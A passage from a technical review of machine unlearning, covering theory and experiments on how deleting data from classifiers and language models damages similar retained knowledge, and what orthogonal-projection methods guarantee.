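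α[2 + β(α³ − 6α² + 11α − 8) + β²(−5α³ + 22α² − 30α + 12) + β³(5α³ − 18α² + 20α − 6)]

As β approaches 1, this simplifies to α²(1 − α)², which is zero for identical tasks, rises to 0.0625 at α = 0.5, and returns to zero for completely rotated tasks. At β = 0 it is 2α, so forgetting grows steadily with dissimilarity. The values below come from the formula.

| Overparameterisation β | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
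|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| 0.99 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Limit as β → 1 | 0.035 | 0.0625 | 0.035 | 0 |

Even with ten parameters for every direction in the data (β = 0.9), the most dissimilar tasks cause the most forgetting. Raising this to 100 almost eliminates forgetting for completely rotated tasks but doesn't reduce it for half-rotated ones.

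The explanation is that a complete rotation in a large space makes the new task almost perpendicular to the old one, since two random directions in p dimensions have an average cosine of about 1/√p in magnitude. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2022) had earlier used this fact to bound the extra error on the first of two such tasks. For n training examples and low noise, the bound shrinks in proportion to √(n/p). But at the interpolation threshold, the old task already occupies the whole space, so the overlap is complete whatever the rotation. Only the residual varies, and it grows with the rotation because the same labels belong to increasingly different inputs.

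Goldfarb and colleagues checked the pattern on small networks that learned MNIST digits and then the same digits with a central square of pixels shuffled. In networks with 400 units per layer, forgetting was worst when the shuffled square was between 16 and 24 pixels wide, in images 28 pixels wide. With only 20 units per layer, the peak was less pronounced, and partly and fully shuffled images caused about the same forgetting.

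### Evidence from networks that learn features

Experiments on deeper networks first drew attention to the peak at intermediate similarity. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) began with two results that seemed to conflict. A classifier that had learned to tell two objects apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when it next learned two other objects than when it learned two animals. But when the first task included two animals and two objects, a later task with two animals made the classifier forget the first task's animals more than its objects.

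Their explanation is that similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained only on objects hasn't learned to represent animals differently, so even the animal task overlaps with what it has learned. A network trained on both groups separates them, which protects what it learned about objects when it is trained on more animals. To test this, Ramasesh and colleagues added a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and reduced forgetting. They then blended the images and labels of the old and new tasks in varying proportions, and forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends.

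They also analysed a simplified network whose features stay fixed after the first task, so only the last layer keeps learning. One training step on the new task changes the output for an old input by at most the product of the step size, the length of a vector of feature overlaps, and the length of the loss gradient with respect to the outputs. Overlap is therefore necessary for forgetting in this model, but it is not sufficient. Identical tasks overlap completely but cause little forgetting, because the gradient is near zero.

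*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) used artificial tasks to control similarity more finely. Two fixed "teacher" networks generated the right answers for two tasks, and a "student" network learned from each in turn, with a separate output layer for each task. The angle between the teachers' input weights set how similar the tasks were, and the student forgot most at intermediate angles.

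The results also depended on when the error was measured. When the teachers' input weights were identical, the student's error on the first task rose quickly after the switch, then levelled off at a low value. In larger networks, Lee, Goldt and Saxe separately varied the features and how the output layer combines them. Peak error during training was lowest when the teachers used different features but combined them in the same way, while final error was lowest when the teachers were identical. Deletion runs are often short, so this kind of temporary damage could still be present when they stop.

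Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, later extended the theory to very wide networks whose features change during training. The change in an old output is still a sum of kernel values times residuals, but the kernel now changes during training too. They found that forgetting rises sharply once feature learning passes a certain strength, and that strong feature learning helps only when the tasks are very similar. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically significant effect of task similarity by itself. Its effect seemed to depend on how complex the tasks were. Intermediate similarity is therefore often, but not always, the worst case in continual learning.

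### Why deletion should be different

None of these results concerns deletion, so what follows is inferred from their formulas. Compatible tasks that overlap more have smaller residuals. This doesn't hold for deletion, which deliberately trains the model away from answers it already gives. The residual is therefore large however closely the forget set resembles the retained knowledge.

In the one-example model, suppose a deletion moves the output for the forget input by 1. The output for a retained input at angle θ then moves by cos θ. If the model fitted that retained input exactly before the deletion, the squared error on it becomes cos²θ.

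| Angle between the inputs | Squared error after learning a compatible task (worst case) | Squared error after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 15° | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| 30° | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 75° | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

For dissimilar inputs the two columns are close. They separate as the angle shrinks, and at zero they are as far apart as possible.

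A theory of very wide networks supports the same conclusion. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, compare tasks using two quantities. Relevant-feature similarity, γ_RF, is high when the features that determine the answers lie in directions that both tasks use. Rule similarity, γ_rule, is high when both tasks also draw the same conclusions from those features. In a simplified version of the theory, the error on the first task after learning the second is

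2(γ_RF − γ_rule)

Forgetting is low when two tasks share both features and rules, or neither. It is worst when they share features but follow different rules. Shan and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with CIFAR-100 images, some of which appeared in both tasks with their labels flipped. Overlap between input features alone did not predict forgetting.

Random labeling creates the same kind of conflict, because the forget images share features with their retained neighbours but their new labels follow no common rule. If γ_rule is close to zero, the formula is approximately 2γ_RF, which rises with overlap and has no peak in the middle.

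This inference leaves out training on the retain set, which can repair some of the damage. It also concerns overlap inside the network, which may not match similarity in meaning. In experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues, the same two categories could overlap a little or a lot, depending on the network's earlier training.

### What theory predicts relative to retraining

Dolgova and Stich examined the question directly, with retraining as the reference. Under gradient ascent in linear regression, as noted earlier, the average extra loss on a retained example x_q grows with the square of its inner product with the deleted example x_f. When there are many training examples, it is approximately

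(x_q · x_f)² · c · σ², where c = [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)ᵀ − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]²

The superscript T is again the number of steps, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the training targets. Because c is the same for every retained example, their extra losses differ only through the inner product. In the earlier example, with x_f = (3, 4), η = 0.01 and five steps, the retained input (4, 3) has an inner product of 24 with the deleted one and an extra loss of about 40σ². The extra loss grows with the square of the inner product, so a retained input with an inner product of 12 would have an extra loss of about 10σ².

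For random labels, Dolgova and Stich analysed a classifier with two classes and more parameters than training examples. Its score for an input x is x · θ, and a score of zero means that it considers the two classes equally likely. They assumed that the original and retrained models give the same scores on all retained training examples. If training uses only the forget set, and no weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters), the unlearned model's score for a retained example differs from the retrained model's by

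a_q · (change in the forget scores), where a_q = (X_F X_Fᵀ)⁻¹ X_F x_q

The rows of X_F are the forget examples, and the superscript means the matrix is transposed. The vector a_q contains the weights that combine the forget examples into the projection of x_q onto their span. This projection replaces the single inner product when several examples are deleted.

Suppose the forget examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a retained example is (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), so its weight on each forget example is 0.6. If random labeling lowers both forget scores by 2, the retained score falls by 2.4. If it lowers one by 2 and raises the other by 2, the retained score does not change. A large projection therefore makes damage possible but does not guarantee it. Cancellation is less likely when the forget set is a single class, because random labels then pull all of its scores towards zero.

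The local pattern also depends on stopping training early. With weight decay, continued training on random labels drives every input's score towards zero on average, so each retained example eventually loses its entire score, whether or not it resembles the forget set.

Training on the full retain set as well can restore the retrained model's scores on every retained example, but not on nearby inputs. These scores match on average over the random labels, and the proof assumes vanishingly weak weight decay.

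The error left on a new input has a simple form. Write the input as a weighted sum of retained and deleted examples, and let v be the weights on the deleted ones. Under the same conditions, its final score differs from the retrained model's by

−v · s_f

where s_f lists the retrained model's scores for the deleted examples. If there is one deleted example, with a weight of 0.5 and a retrained score of 2, the new input's score ends up 1 too low. The gap arises because random labels pull the deleted example's score to zero, whereas retraining would have left it at 2. An engineer who checks only the retain set would find no damage at all.

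### Tests on digits and couches

In their first experiment with real images, Dolgova and Stich deleted the digit 9 from an MNIST classifier, using either gradient ascent or random labels. Neither method trained on retained data. They compared accuracy on each remaining digit with that of a retrained model, averaging over ten repeats. For both methods, accuracy fell further for digits whose internal representations were closer to 9's. With only nine remaining classes, this is modest evidence for a trend.

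The CIFAR-100 experiments removed part of the couch class from a ResNet-56 network. The table shows accuracy on the training images the network was supposed to remember. Influence unlearning estimates how the deleted images affected the parameters and tries to reverse that effect. The local teacher is Dolgova and Stich's proposed remedy.

| Method | All retained images, half the couches deleted | Retained couches, half deleted | Retained couches, 90% deleted |
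|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 68.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 32.4% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 17.6% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 75.6% |

Averaging over all retained images hides most of the damage. After half the couch images were deleted, influence unlearning trailed retraining by only 0.3 percentage points across all retained images, but by 25 points on the retained couches. When 90% of the couch images were deleted, the gap on the remaining couches grew to 81 points.

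Dolgova and Stich also grouped images by the cosine similarity between the model's internal representation of each image and its average representation of the forget set. For the existing methods, accuracy and confidence differed most from those of a retrained model in the most similar groups, among both training and test images. They report the same pattern for five other CIFAR-100 classes and for a small vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers.

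These results support the prediction that damage rises with overlap, but the couch experiments are confounded. The retained couches look like the deleted images and also share their label, so some of the harm may come from training the model to stop answering "couch". The MNIST experiment avoids this problem because it deletes the whole class, so no retained image has the label 9.

### Softer targets from a local teacher

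If the lasting damage comes from the gap between the training target and the retrained model's answer, a better target should reduce it. The ideal target would be the retrained model's own prediction, which is unavailable without retraining. Dolgova and Stich approximate it with a method called Local Teacher Distillation:

1. Find the retained images whose internal representations are most similar to the average for the forget set. The couch experiment with half the class deleted used 1,000 of them.
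2. Train a small new network, the teacher, on these images with their true labels. The teacher never sees the deleted images.
3. Use the teacher to assign class probabilities to each deleted image, keeping the three largest and rescaling them to add up to one.
4. Train the original model to match these probabilities on the forget set and the true labels on the retain set.

With half the couches deleted, the teacher recognised 47.9% of the deleted images, almost the same as the retrained model's 47.4%. The final model recognised 53.4% of them, compared with 73.2% after random labeling. The whole procedure took about a seventh as long as retraining.

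In one variation of the method, the teacher learned from randomly chosen retained images instead of similar ones. It recognised only 0.3% of the deleted couches, and the final model recognised 20.0%, far fewer than a retrained model would. Accuracy on the retained couches was still 97.6%, so the local targets cannot explain the high score on those images, which probably comes from training on the retain set. The theory predicts that any benefit from local targets should appear on new couches instead. On those, the model scored 43.0% with a local teacher and 37.6% with one trained on random images, compared with 49.6% for retraining. The local teacher's advantage is in the predicted direction, but it is about as large as the variation between runs.

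The teacher must also learn without access to the old model's knowledge. In one variation, Dolgova and Stich trained a classifier on the original network's internal representations and used it as the teacher. This teacher recognised 98.5% of the deleted couch images, because the representations still contained what the original network had learned from those images. As a result, the final model forgot almost nothing.

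The local teacher has clear limits. On new couches, random labeling came closer to the results of retraining. When 90% of the couches had been deleted, accuracy on the remaining ones was still 23 points lower with the local teacher than with retraining. The method selects images by their similarity to one average, which assumes that the forget set is fairly uniform. A more varied set might need several teachers. The method also aims to reproduce retraining, which is the wrong standard for removing hazardous knowledge.

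## How far does the damage spread in language models?

Deleting knowledge from a language model does the most damage to knowledge close to the forget set, though topics with no apparent connection to it often suffer too. General exam scores can fall by only about a point while the model loses much of what it knew about neighbouring subjects, so they can fail to reflect most of the damage. An individual fact's similarity to the forget set only weakly predicts whether the model retains it.

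### From the forget set to distant topics

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tracked the damage across many subjects. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. From each topic they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages. They deleted each of the 100 sets separately from two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model towards its own predictions with the unwanted words made less likely.

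Their main measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word piece. They divide the perplexity after deletion by the perplexity before it, so a ratio of 1 means no change. When they used gradient ascent on Llama, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Knowledge tested | Perplexity ratio | Quiz accuracy before | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
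| Other passages on the same topic | 3.80 | 57.9% | 3.6 points |
| Passages on other topics | 2.42 | 59.0% | 2.9 points |

The average perplexity ratios followed this order for both models and all three methods, but the amount of damage varied widely. On the forget set, the ratio reached 12.85 for gradient ascent on Qwen and stayed between 1.05 and 1.65 for NPO and UNDIAL. NPO and UNDIAL did less damage elsewhere partly because they had less effect on the forget set.

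To allow for this, Su and colleagues divide the logarithm of the perplexity ratio on other passages by the same logarithm for the forget set. A result of 0 means that no damage spread, and 1 means that the other passages were damaged as much as the forget set. The averages in the table give about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. Quiz accuracy fell 39% as much on the same topic as on the forget set, and 31% as much on other topics. Damage to the same topic was therefore closer to that of the forget set when measured by perplexity, but closer to that of other topics when measured by quiz accuracy. The gradient ascent runs had no retain data to limit the damage, so most practical methods should spread it less.

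### Neighbouring facts about people and places

In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern within a retain set. They measured how far each retained example lay from the forget set in the model's internal representation, and how much the model's answer to that example changed after deletion. Answers to closer examples changed more.

They also used RWKU to delete famous people from Llama-3-8B. The table compares scores on RWKU's neighbour questions with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. KARU is their own method, which uses reinforcement learning to discourage the model from using words that reveal the deleted facts.

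| Method | Deleted people (lower is better) | Neighbouring subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| KARU | 22.6 | 71.1 | 63.0 |

The neighbour score fell by 8 to 17 points, while MMLU changed by at most half a point. Gradient ascent did the least damage to neighbours, but it also removed very little of the target knowledge.

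One experiment in KARU provides more than correlational evidence. When Xu and colleagues trained more often on the retained examples closest to the forget set, the neighbour score rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The score on the deleted people changed by half a point or less. Nearby examples therefore seem to need more protection than the rest, but the neighbour score is an average over all neighbour questions, so it does not show whether the closest facts gained most.

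*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) compared retained facts by their similarity to the deleted ones. Its benchmark, also called GONE, is built from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as the "capital" link from France to Paris. The retained facts share a subject with a deleted fact, but their answers are more than three links away from the deleted answer. The deletion method combined NPO with ordinary training on neighbouring facts.

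After deletion, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.85 in the quarter of retained facts least similar to the deleted ones (average cosine similarity 0.48) and 0.75 in the most similar quarter (0.61). This gap fits the pattern, but Dahal and colleagues do not give the probabilities in each quarter before deletion, so some of it may already have existed. The probability also may not fall steadily as similarity rises. In their test on Llama, the average over all retained facts was 0.852 after deletion. If the quarters come from that test, the two middle ones must average about 0.90, which is higher than the least similar quarter.

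### Benign biology after hazardous biology is removed

Li and colleagues observed in 2024 that introductory virology was lost along with hazardous knowledge. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how much harmless biology disappears in this way. They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions and retrieved up to 1,000 of the closest Wikipedia articles for each. A language model then wrote 352,961 questions from the articles. For the influenza B virus, the closest articles cover other strains of flu, articles ranked between about 250 and 500 cover general subjects such as herd immunity, and those beyond 500 are unrelated.

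Accuracy fell most near the hazardous topics for all eight deletion methods tested on Llama-3-8B, and it recovered with distance from those topics for nearly all of them. The recovery was smooth for Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains the model to imitate one that does not know the subject. Gradient difference caused steep losses at every distance. The curve of accuracy against distance was almost the same across four model families for ELM and across two for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), so the spread may depend more on the method than on the model. These results cover only biology, and the curves could look different for chemistry or computer security.

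Performance fell much less on questions about the closest neighbours than on the WMDP questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues think current methods suppress particular ways of phrasing a subject more than the underlying concepts. But the questions come from different sources, so the ones written from Wikipedia may ask about easier or better-known facts.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found heavier damage when the model had to write its own answers. They took keywords from biology texts of the kind used for deletion, generated harmless questions about them and removed any that could be answered from the texts. On the remaining 105 questions, RMU lowered the average answer quality, graded by another language model, from 7.8 to 4.5 out of 10. Almost 46% of the answers received the lowest grade, which usually means they were incomplete or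 gibberish. For example, the model could not explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

In the same work, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second model to find questions that the damaged model would answer badly, and kept only its most successful finds. After filtering, 75 questions remained, and 98.7% of the answers to them received the lowest grade. This shows that such failures exist well beyond the original keywords, but because the questions were selected for bad answers, the figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet one.

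### Facts linked by logic or by wording

Some related facts ought to disappear with the deleted one. If a model no longer knows who directed a film, it should also fail to name the director's home country when asked about the film. *GONE* tests such consequences with reversed questions, which ask for the subject instead of the answer, and with chains of two or three facts. Its score is 1 minus the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so higher values mean more forgetting. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

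| Method | Direct question | Reversed question | Chain of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| NPO with training on neighbours | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

NPO impaired the model's answers to direct questions about a fact far more than its answers to reversed ones, so unlearning can affect two questions unequally even when they are closely connected logically. The perfect score for chains is harder to interpret, because the model would get the same score if it had forgotten another fact in the chain that it should have kept, such as the director's nationality.

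Deleting one fact can also damage others that have the same form. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight updates that would remove different facts. The update for "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", though neither fact follows from the other. Most of what the two updates change is general, such as how the model handles the word "capital". Sondej and Yang suggest that removing hazardous biology knowledge harms benign biology knowledge in the same way. The first-order rule predicts damage from this similarity, but they did not measure how often the model failed to name Madrid after the Paris fact was removed.

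### What distant retain sets and averages hide

Many evaluations use MMLU to test whether the model has kept everything it should. Most MMLU subjects have little to do with the deleted material, and damage to a few of them barely affects the average. If a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 30% on one of 57 equally weighted subjects, the overall score drops by about half a point. Averages can also hide damage in image classifiers, so *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) tests the retained image closest to each deleted one.

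A distant retain set can also leave neighbours unprotected during training. When Dahal and colleagues applied their method to RWKU, they drew the retain set from tests of general abilities. The neighbour score fell from 90.7 to 57.7, but factual accuracy rose slightly and fluency hardly changed, so checking only those general abilities would have revealed almost no harm.

Adding more general text may not solve this. *RA$^2$* (2026) varied the number of Wikipedia passages in the retain set while keeping the number of training presentations the same. With 25 passages instead of 500, MMLU stayed at about 56%, but a separate score for abilities close to the hazardous material rose from 41.8% to 51.8%. Results at the intermediate set sizes showed no steady trend, so this is weak evidence that fewer passages are better, but it does show that one score can change while the other stays about the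 same.

Using retain data closer to the forget set helps somewhat. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), replacing neighbouring text with general Wikipedia text lowered the neighbour score from 0.584 to 0.564 for one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 for another. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) found that using several kinds of neighbours together worked better than using any single kind.

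Repairing losses after finding them is harder. Ko and colleagues removed harmful answers about drugs and weapons from a model, then trained it further on the questions it now answered badly. Depending on the training objective, between 10% and 90% of its answers to the original harmful prompts became harmful again. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the deletion from the start. The share of neighbouring questions with the lowest grade was 38.5% before this process, then 8.1%, 65.2% and 27.6% after successive rounds. Each round also caused new failures elsewhere.

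### When a wrong score does not mean lost knowledge

A model may refuse to answer a question even though its weights still encode the answer. *GONE* includes a method that only adds an instruction to refuse questions about the deleted fact. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so the model loses no knowledge, but on Llama the score for retained facts still fell from 0.728 to 0.273, with a refusal rate of 71.5%.

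Some definitions do not separate refusals from lost knowledge. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal as a "knowledge hole" if the original model answered the question correctly. That makes sense for users, who get no answer either way, but it is misleading as evidence of interference in the weights. The neighbour scores for KARU may also mislead, because KARU rewards refusals about deleted people and may teach the model to refuse questions about their associates.

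Scores for retained facts can also rise after deletion. With NPO, the score in *GONE* went up from 0.728 to 0.938. Deletion is unlikely to have taught the model new facts. The training probably changed how the model phrased its answers, which would affect the score because it depends on wording shared with the reference answer.

Multiple-choice tests avoid problems of phrasing, but their scores can be distorted if some letters are correct more often than others. In the biology questions written for *RippleBench*, the correct answer is C 44% of the time and D only 8% of the time. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons, because the models before and after deletion answer the same questions. But deletion could change which letter a model tends to choose when guessing. A model that always chose C would score 44%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

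### Closeness or weak storage?

Facts close to the forget set may differ from distant ones in other ways, such as how common they are in the training data or how well the model learned them. The same disturbance can erase a weakly learned fact and leave a well-learned one usable. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, and a deletion lowers the log-odds of the correct one by 1. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9, that falls to 0.77 and the model still answers correctly, but if it gave 0.6, that falls to 0.36 and the model gets the question wrong.

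*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) provides evidence that facts with more connections are also stored more strongly. The study used facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before any deletion, the models recalled facts more often when those facts were more entangled with the models' other knowledge, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51.

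If neighbours of the forget set are also well connected, they may start out stronger than distant facts, and a simple comparison would understate the effect of closeness, whereas it would overstate it if they are obscure. Comparing facts that had the same probability before deletion would remove much of this uncertainty, but neither the quarters in *GONE* nor the distance curves in *RippleBench* are matched this way.

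### Predicting damage before deletion

Su and colleagues tried to predict the spread of damage without running the deletion. Their predictor compares a forget set with another set of passages using 80 features, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the sets' average embeddings. That distance was the most predictive single feature. On topics left out of its training data, the best version of the predictor explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in damage, depending on the model and deletion method.

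How well it ranks the sets is less clear. For UNDIAL, the reported rank correlations are 0.86 to 0.90 across both models, but a separate comparison gives only 0.59 for Llama under the same test procedure. In that comparison, the distance between average embeddings, together with a few related features, did as well as the full set of features for UNDIAL but clearly worse for gradient ascent and NPO.

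Even the higher figures apply to sets of 50 passages. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual passages, so a relationship that is weak for single passages can look strong for sets. If similarity to the forget set has a correlation of 0.4 with damage to single passages, its correlation with the average damage to sets of 50 can be about 0.95. This assumes that the passages in each set are equally similar to the forget set and that their other differences are independent.

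Leverage is a more refined measure than plain similarity, but the rank correlations Zhao and colleagues found between leverage and disturbance for single examples on TOFU account for only 7% to 24% of the variation in rank. Shah and colleagues predict which deleted facts will leak on individual prompts, but not which retained facts will be lost.

An engineer could use such predictions to decide which topics to test first or where to add retain data. To find out whether a particular fact survived, the engineer still has to test the model on that fact.

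## What does projecting an update away from retained knowledge guarantee?

Orthogonal projection comes in two main versions. One projects updates away from the gradients of the retained outputs, which keeps those outputs fixed as long as the network behaves like a linear model in its parameters. The other restricts each layer's weight change to input directions orthogonal to the retained activations, which keeps the retained outputs exactly the same, however large the change. Both guarantees apply to the examples used to compute the projection but don't automatically extend to neighbouring knowledge outside the retain set.

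### What a projection removes and what it costs

In the two-parameter example, the forget gradient is g_f = (3, 4) and the retain gradient is g_r = (4, 3). Projection subtracts from g_f its component along g_r:

g̃ = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r = (3, 4) − 0.96 × (4, 3) = (−0.84, 1.12)

The projected gradient g̃ is orthogonal to g_r, so a small step along it leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) proved that a small projected step never worsens its own objective, because g_f · g̃ equals ‖g̃‖², which cannot be negative. But progress can be slow. With a step size of 0.01, the forget loss rises by 0.01 × 1.96 = 0.0196, compared with 0.25 without projection. Projection preserves a fraction 1 − cos²α = 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784 of the increase, where α is the angle between g_f and g_r.

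A larger step size can make up the difference, but to raise the forget loss by 0.25, the step size would have to be about 13 times larger, and the parameters would move 3.6 times as far as under gradient ascent. The curvature term that the first-order rule ignores grows with the square of the distance. If the loss curves equally in both directions, that term also becomes about 13 times larger, so the retain loss may no longer stay flat.

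| Cosine between the gradients | Share of the rise in forget loss left after projection | Distance needed for the full rise, relative to gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.2 |
| 0.84 | 29% | 1.8 |
| 0.96 | 8% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0% | No distance is enough |

Sondej and Yang found a cosine similarity of 0.84 between the updates that would remove knowledge of the capitals of France and Spain. Protecting the fact about Madrid while deleting the one about Paris would therefore leave about 29% of each step's progress. Protection slows deletion most when the protected knowledge overlaps heavily with the forget set, and unprotected deletion tends to damage that same knowledge most.

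### Orthogonal Gradient Descent

Farajtabar and colleagues extended this projection to many retained examples in a method called Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD). After the network has learned a task, OGD takes a sample of its training examples and computes the gradient of the network's score for the correct class of each one. It then turns these gradients into perpendicular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, by subtracting from each gradient its components along the vectors already found. During later training, every update leaves out all the components along these vectors:

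θ ← θ − η(g − Σᵢ (g · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖²) vᵢ)

Here g is the gradient of the new task's loss. For deletion, g would be the gradient of the forget loss, and the vectors vᵢ would come from the retain set.

OGD projects updates away from stored output gradients instead of loss gradients. A well-fitted example can have a loss gradient of zero, so projecting against it would remove nothing, even from an update that changes the example's output. The output gradient does not depend on the residual, so projecting against it keeps the output unchanged to first order.

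Doan and colleagues point out that projecting against loss gradients gives well-learned tasks the least protection. This matters most when a method averages gradients before projecting, because a well-fitted example has a small gradient that barely affects the direction of the average. When a method projects against a single nonzero gradient, the gradient's length makes no difference because projection depends only on its direction.

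### The no-forgetting theorem

Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that, under two assumptions, OGD forgets nothing about its stored examples. In the lazy regime, a parameter change Δθ moves the output for a retained input x by exactly ∇f(x) · Δθ. Every OGD step is at right angles to ∇f(x), and so is any sum of these steps. The output for x therefore stays what it was when the network finished learning x's task, however many tasks follow.

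The guarantee assumes that the output gradients stay constant and that the memory holds the gradient of every protected example. It holds even if the new task is incompatible with the old ones, so it also covers gradient ascent on a forget set. In practice, the first assumption is less likely to hold under ascent, because the errors can grow exponentially and move the parameters far from their starting values.

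The second assumption takes a lot of memory to satisfy for a language model. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes. Storing one for each of the 3,600 retained question-and-answer pairs in the TOFU variant described earlier would take about 50 terabytes, and each answer contains many word pieces, each with its own output gradients. Abbana Bennani and colleagues had to use small networks for their harder image tests because OGD needs so much memory.

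A model may also have learned too much for projection to protect all of it. Farajtabar and colleagues argue that a perpendicular direction always exists because a network has at least about as many parameters as training examples. Large language models have billions of parameters but learn from trillions of word pieces, so this argument does not guarantee that any direction would remain if a method protected everything the model had learned.

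### What happens when the gradients change

In continual learning, OGD computes gradients at the end of a task, and they go out of date because it no longer has access to the old data. Abbana Bennani and colleagues measured the effect with OGD+, a variant that saves some old examples and recomputes their gradients after every task. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks. The second column gives the number of trainable parameters per training example, averaged over tasks.

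| Benchmark | Parameters per example | Forgetting with OGD | Forgetting with OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 2 | 9.7 points | 6.0 points |
| MNIST, rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 points | 8.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks | 28 | 20.9 points | 21.6 points |
| CUB200, bird photographs | 1,166 | 13.0 points | 12.9 points |

Recomputing the gradients cut forgetting by about half on rotated digits and by more than a third on shuffled pixels, but made no clear difference on the other two benchmarks. Abbana Bennani and colleagues attribute this to kernels changing less in more overparameterised networks. Doan and colleagues likewise found that the kernel stayed nearly constant on CIFAR-100 after the first task.

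Yet the networks lost 13 to 21 points on those two benchmarks, so outdated gradients cannot be the main cause there. The theorem covers only training examples whose gradients are in memory, and forgetting on the other examples is a likely explanation for the loss. In a separate test on stored examples alone, wider networks lost less of their accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

How well OGD prevents forgetting also depends on step size. In *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on five rotated versions of MNIST. At a learning rate of 0.01, OGD forgot about as much as ordinary training. At 0.00001, forgetting was low with either method. With ordinary training, the parameters moved 8.2 units on average at the higher rate and 1.2 at the lower one. OGD's guarantee requires the solutions to successive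 tasks to lie close together, which they did not at the higher rate.

Later theory is still restricted to networks whose gradients stay nearly constant during training. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) bounds forgetting on both training and test data, but only for a two-layer network in the lazy regime.

Recomputing the gradients on the retain set before every deletion step keeps them from becoming outdated. The remaining error comes from curvature within each step, and smaller steps reduce it.

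### Weight changes that leave the outputs exactly the same

The other kind of guarantee avoids the linear approximation by working with activations. Write h₀ for the network's input and h₁, h₂ and so on for the activations that leave each layer. Layer ℓ multiplies the activations it receives by its weight matrix W_ℓ and applies a fixed function σ:

h_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ h_ℓ₋₁)

Suppose that a deletion adds ΔW_ℓ to the weights of each layer, and that for every retained input and every layer

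ΔW_ℓ h_ℓ₋₁ = 0

where the activations are those of the original network. The outputs for the retained inputs then cannot change:

1. The first layer receives the input itself. Since (W₁ + ΔW₁)h₀ = W₁h₀, it passes on the same h₁ as before.
2. The second layer therefore receives the same h₁ as before. Since ΔW₂h₁ = 0, it passes on the same h₂.
3. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the output.

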